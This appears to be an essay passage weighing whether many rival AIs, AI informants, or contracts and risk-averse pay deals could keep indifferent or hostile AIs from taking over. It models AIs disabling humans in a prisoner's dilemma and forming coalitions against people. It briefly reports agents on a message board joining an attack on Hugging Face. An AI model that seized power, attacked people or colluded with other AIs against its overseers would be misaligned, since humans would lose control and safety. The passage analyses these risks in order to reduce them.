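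In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who are kind and law-abiding but want to spend all their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find this a waste, but in a liberal society they have no more right to stop it than to stop someone from collecting stamps. The paperclip maximizer is frightening because it would kill people and take their property. That fear is different from regret that someone else is spending their own resources on something pointless.

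This example suggests that people need AIs to respect their lives and property more than they need AIs to share their tastes. Yudkowsky could reply that if such a sect eventually owned nearly everything, most of the future would still be paperclips. He would be right, but the people alive at the time could live well. How bad that outcome would be depends on how much one cares about what happens in distant galaxies.

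MacAskill is more pessimistic about human rulers than Carlsmith is about humans in general, because he thinks the struggle for supreme power favours ruthless people. Those who have gained total power include Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Once in power, such people also stop hearing the disagreement that might correct them. He would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies, rather than one country, to build superintelligence. If each of five countries had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and these chances were independent, all five would do so only about once in 3,000 cases. But the chances might not be independent, since a worldwide crisis could push all five countries the same way. The same doubt applies to a mixture of AIs.

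### Rivalry among AIs

*Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so people should have them compete with and inform on one another. Brin bases this proposal on how societies restrain powerful humans. A lawyer may be far cleverer than her client, but the client can hire another lawyer to oppose her. Science and markets also correct many errors by letting rivals look for them.

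Such rivalry requires AIs to have separate identities, as Brin wants, because systems under one controller cannot be real rivals. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, Brin (2023) says the rivalry also needs rules. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) adds that AIs could easily divide themselves into units but might find it hard to keep those units apart.

He hopes that powerful AIs might choose to have rivals because they would see that open societies have been far more creative than rigid hierarchies. They might also wonder why the universe shows no sign of other civilizations, and conclude that most had stagnated under a single ruler. This could appeal to an AI that valued creativity, but one that already held nearly all the power would be taking a large risk by creating rivals. Those rivals also wouldn't have to include humans.

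Yann LeCun prefers many AIs for a more political reason. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", because a few companies would control what people read and hear. In an older interview, Gizmodo asked him about a hypothetical trading program that buys a large stock of food and destroys the rest of the world's supply to raise the price. LeCun answered that most companies are neither good nor evil but maximize profit, and that rules and laws keep them from wrecking the economy. He expected the same to be true of AI.

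People can live with largely indifferent companies because companies need people as workers and customers and answer to human courts. Rivalry alone does not give competitors a reason to protect bystanders. For example, competing fishing fleets may watch one another closely for illegal nets because each wants its share of the catch, but none of them acts on behalf of the fish. If people stopped being voters, customers and judges, they could be in a position similar to that of the fish among competing AIs.

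The attack on Hugging Face is a small piece of evidence about whether AIs would inform on one another. Nearly all the agents on the message board joined in. Nobody had given them a reason to compete, so this doesn't refute Brin, but it does suggest that developers would have to create rivalry deliberately.

Some critics of value fragility think competition would at least prevent a dull future. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay, on the page *What is human morals and metamorals?*, argues that an AI can relentlessly pursue one imprecise goal only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage, and that otherwise it has to adapt to others. The result might be more varied than a universe of paperclips, but it could still have no people in it. Carlsmith thinks an ecosystem of AIs that each maximize a different office supply might be better than having only one such AI, but he asks whether "all the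 humans" would still be dead.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that strangers with different values are not automatically a threat. Population growth constantly adds people with different values and reduces each person's share of power, yet it has not generally made people worse off. The commenter thought the same might be true of adding AIs somewhat more capable than humans, but allowed that it could go badly if the AIs formed a coalition against people or remained outside human culture. Newcomers have usually benefited existing people because both sides gain from trade, so the comparison is most reassuring while people still have something that AIs want.

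### One friendly AI in ten

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a thousand AIs with different strange aims would be no safer than one, and that people need at least some AIs that specifically want them to flourish. They concede that if developers could make one AI in ten good, people might get a tenth of the universe through a deal between the good AIs and the rest. But they don't think anyone can currently make a good AI even 10% of the time.

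Suppose, more optimistically, that there are ten AIs and each has a 10% chance of being friendly. On average one of them will be. If their characters are independent, the chance that at least one is friendly is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If all ten AIs turn out the same way because their developers used the same data and methods, the chance that any of them is friendly is only 10%, the same as with a single AI. Current models give fairly similar answers about their values, which puts them closer to this case than to one where each AI turns out independently.

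A friendly AI also has to be strong enough to make the others bargain with it. If the ten AIs are equally powerful, people might need several on their side.

| Friendly AIs needed | Chance if the ten are independent | Chance if they share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 | about 0.01% | 10% |

Variety therefore helps if one or two allies are enough but hurts if people need three or more. Carlsmith writes more generally that goodness will need "some share of strength", at least enough to protect itself.

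That share might be small. An AI with a tenth of all power could offer the others some of its own resources in return for leaving people alone. The Earth needs little sunlight, so the AI could easily compensate the others for it. But they would have no reason to bargain if they could destroy that AI at little risk.

Variety also makes it more likely that at least one AI is hostile. If each AI independently has a 1% chance of being hostile, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including a hostile one, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes one. A mixture would protect people only if the other AIs could stop the hostile one before it did irreversible damage. That would be easier with crimes such as fraud, which take time and leave records, than with an engineered disease that spreads before anyone notices.

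### Bargaining with AIs that don't care about people

People might not need a friendly AI if they could make peace worthwhile for an indifferent one. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law, humans and AIs will probably be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though both would prefer peace.

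Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. If the resulting trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still do better to attack if it expected to be attacked, so each would need good reason to trust the other's promises.

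MacAskill proposes making such deals with AIs that have some chance of taking over but could easily fail. People could give these AIs an income and decent conditions, pay them for useful work, or reward them for revealing that they or other AIs are misaligned. He compares this to rich democracies, where rebellions are rare and most people have a lot to lose and little to gain by rebelling.

The price of a deal would depend on how risk-averse the AI is. MacAskill values the world economy at roughly $1 quadrillion. An AI that valued money in direct proportion to the amount would want at least $500 trillion to give up a 50% chance of taking it all. He therefore suggests training AIs to be risk-averse, so that they would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on a vast one.

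| How the AI values money | Certain payment as good as a 50% chance of $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | $500 trillion |
| By its square root | $250 trillion |
| By its logarithm, if failure leaves it with $1 | About $32 million |

Mild risk aversion would only halve the price, but with the strong risk aversion in the last row, a large company could afford it. Even an AI that was not risk-averse might settle for very little if its chances were poor. A one-in-a-billion-billion chance of $1 quadrillion is worth a tenth of a cent to such an AI.

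MacAskill recognises that an AI would have two reasons to doubt such an offer. It could not sue a company that broke its promise, since no legal system yet enforces contracts with AIs. It also could not easily tell whether the offer was real, because the company controls everything the AI sees and might be running the same conversation thousands of times as a test. He thinks people can solve both problems, at least largely, but only if AI companies build a record of keeping their promises.

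Developers would also have to instil the risk aversion, using the same imperfect training that might fail to make an AI friendly. This one trait might be easier to instil than the whole of human values, and researchers could test for it with small gambles. But an AI that was cautious about thousands of dollars might not be cautious about control of the world. And if it became nearly certain that it could take everything, even a very risk-averse AI would have little reason to accept less.
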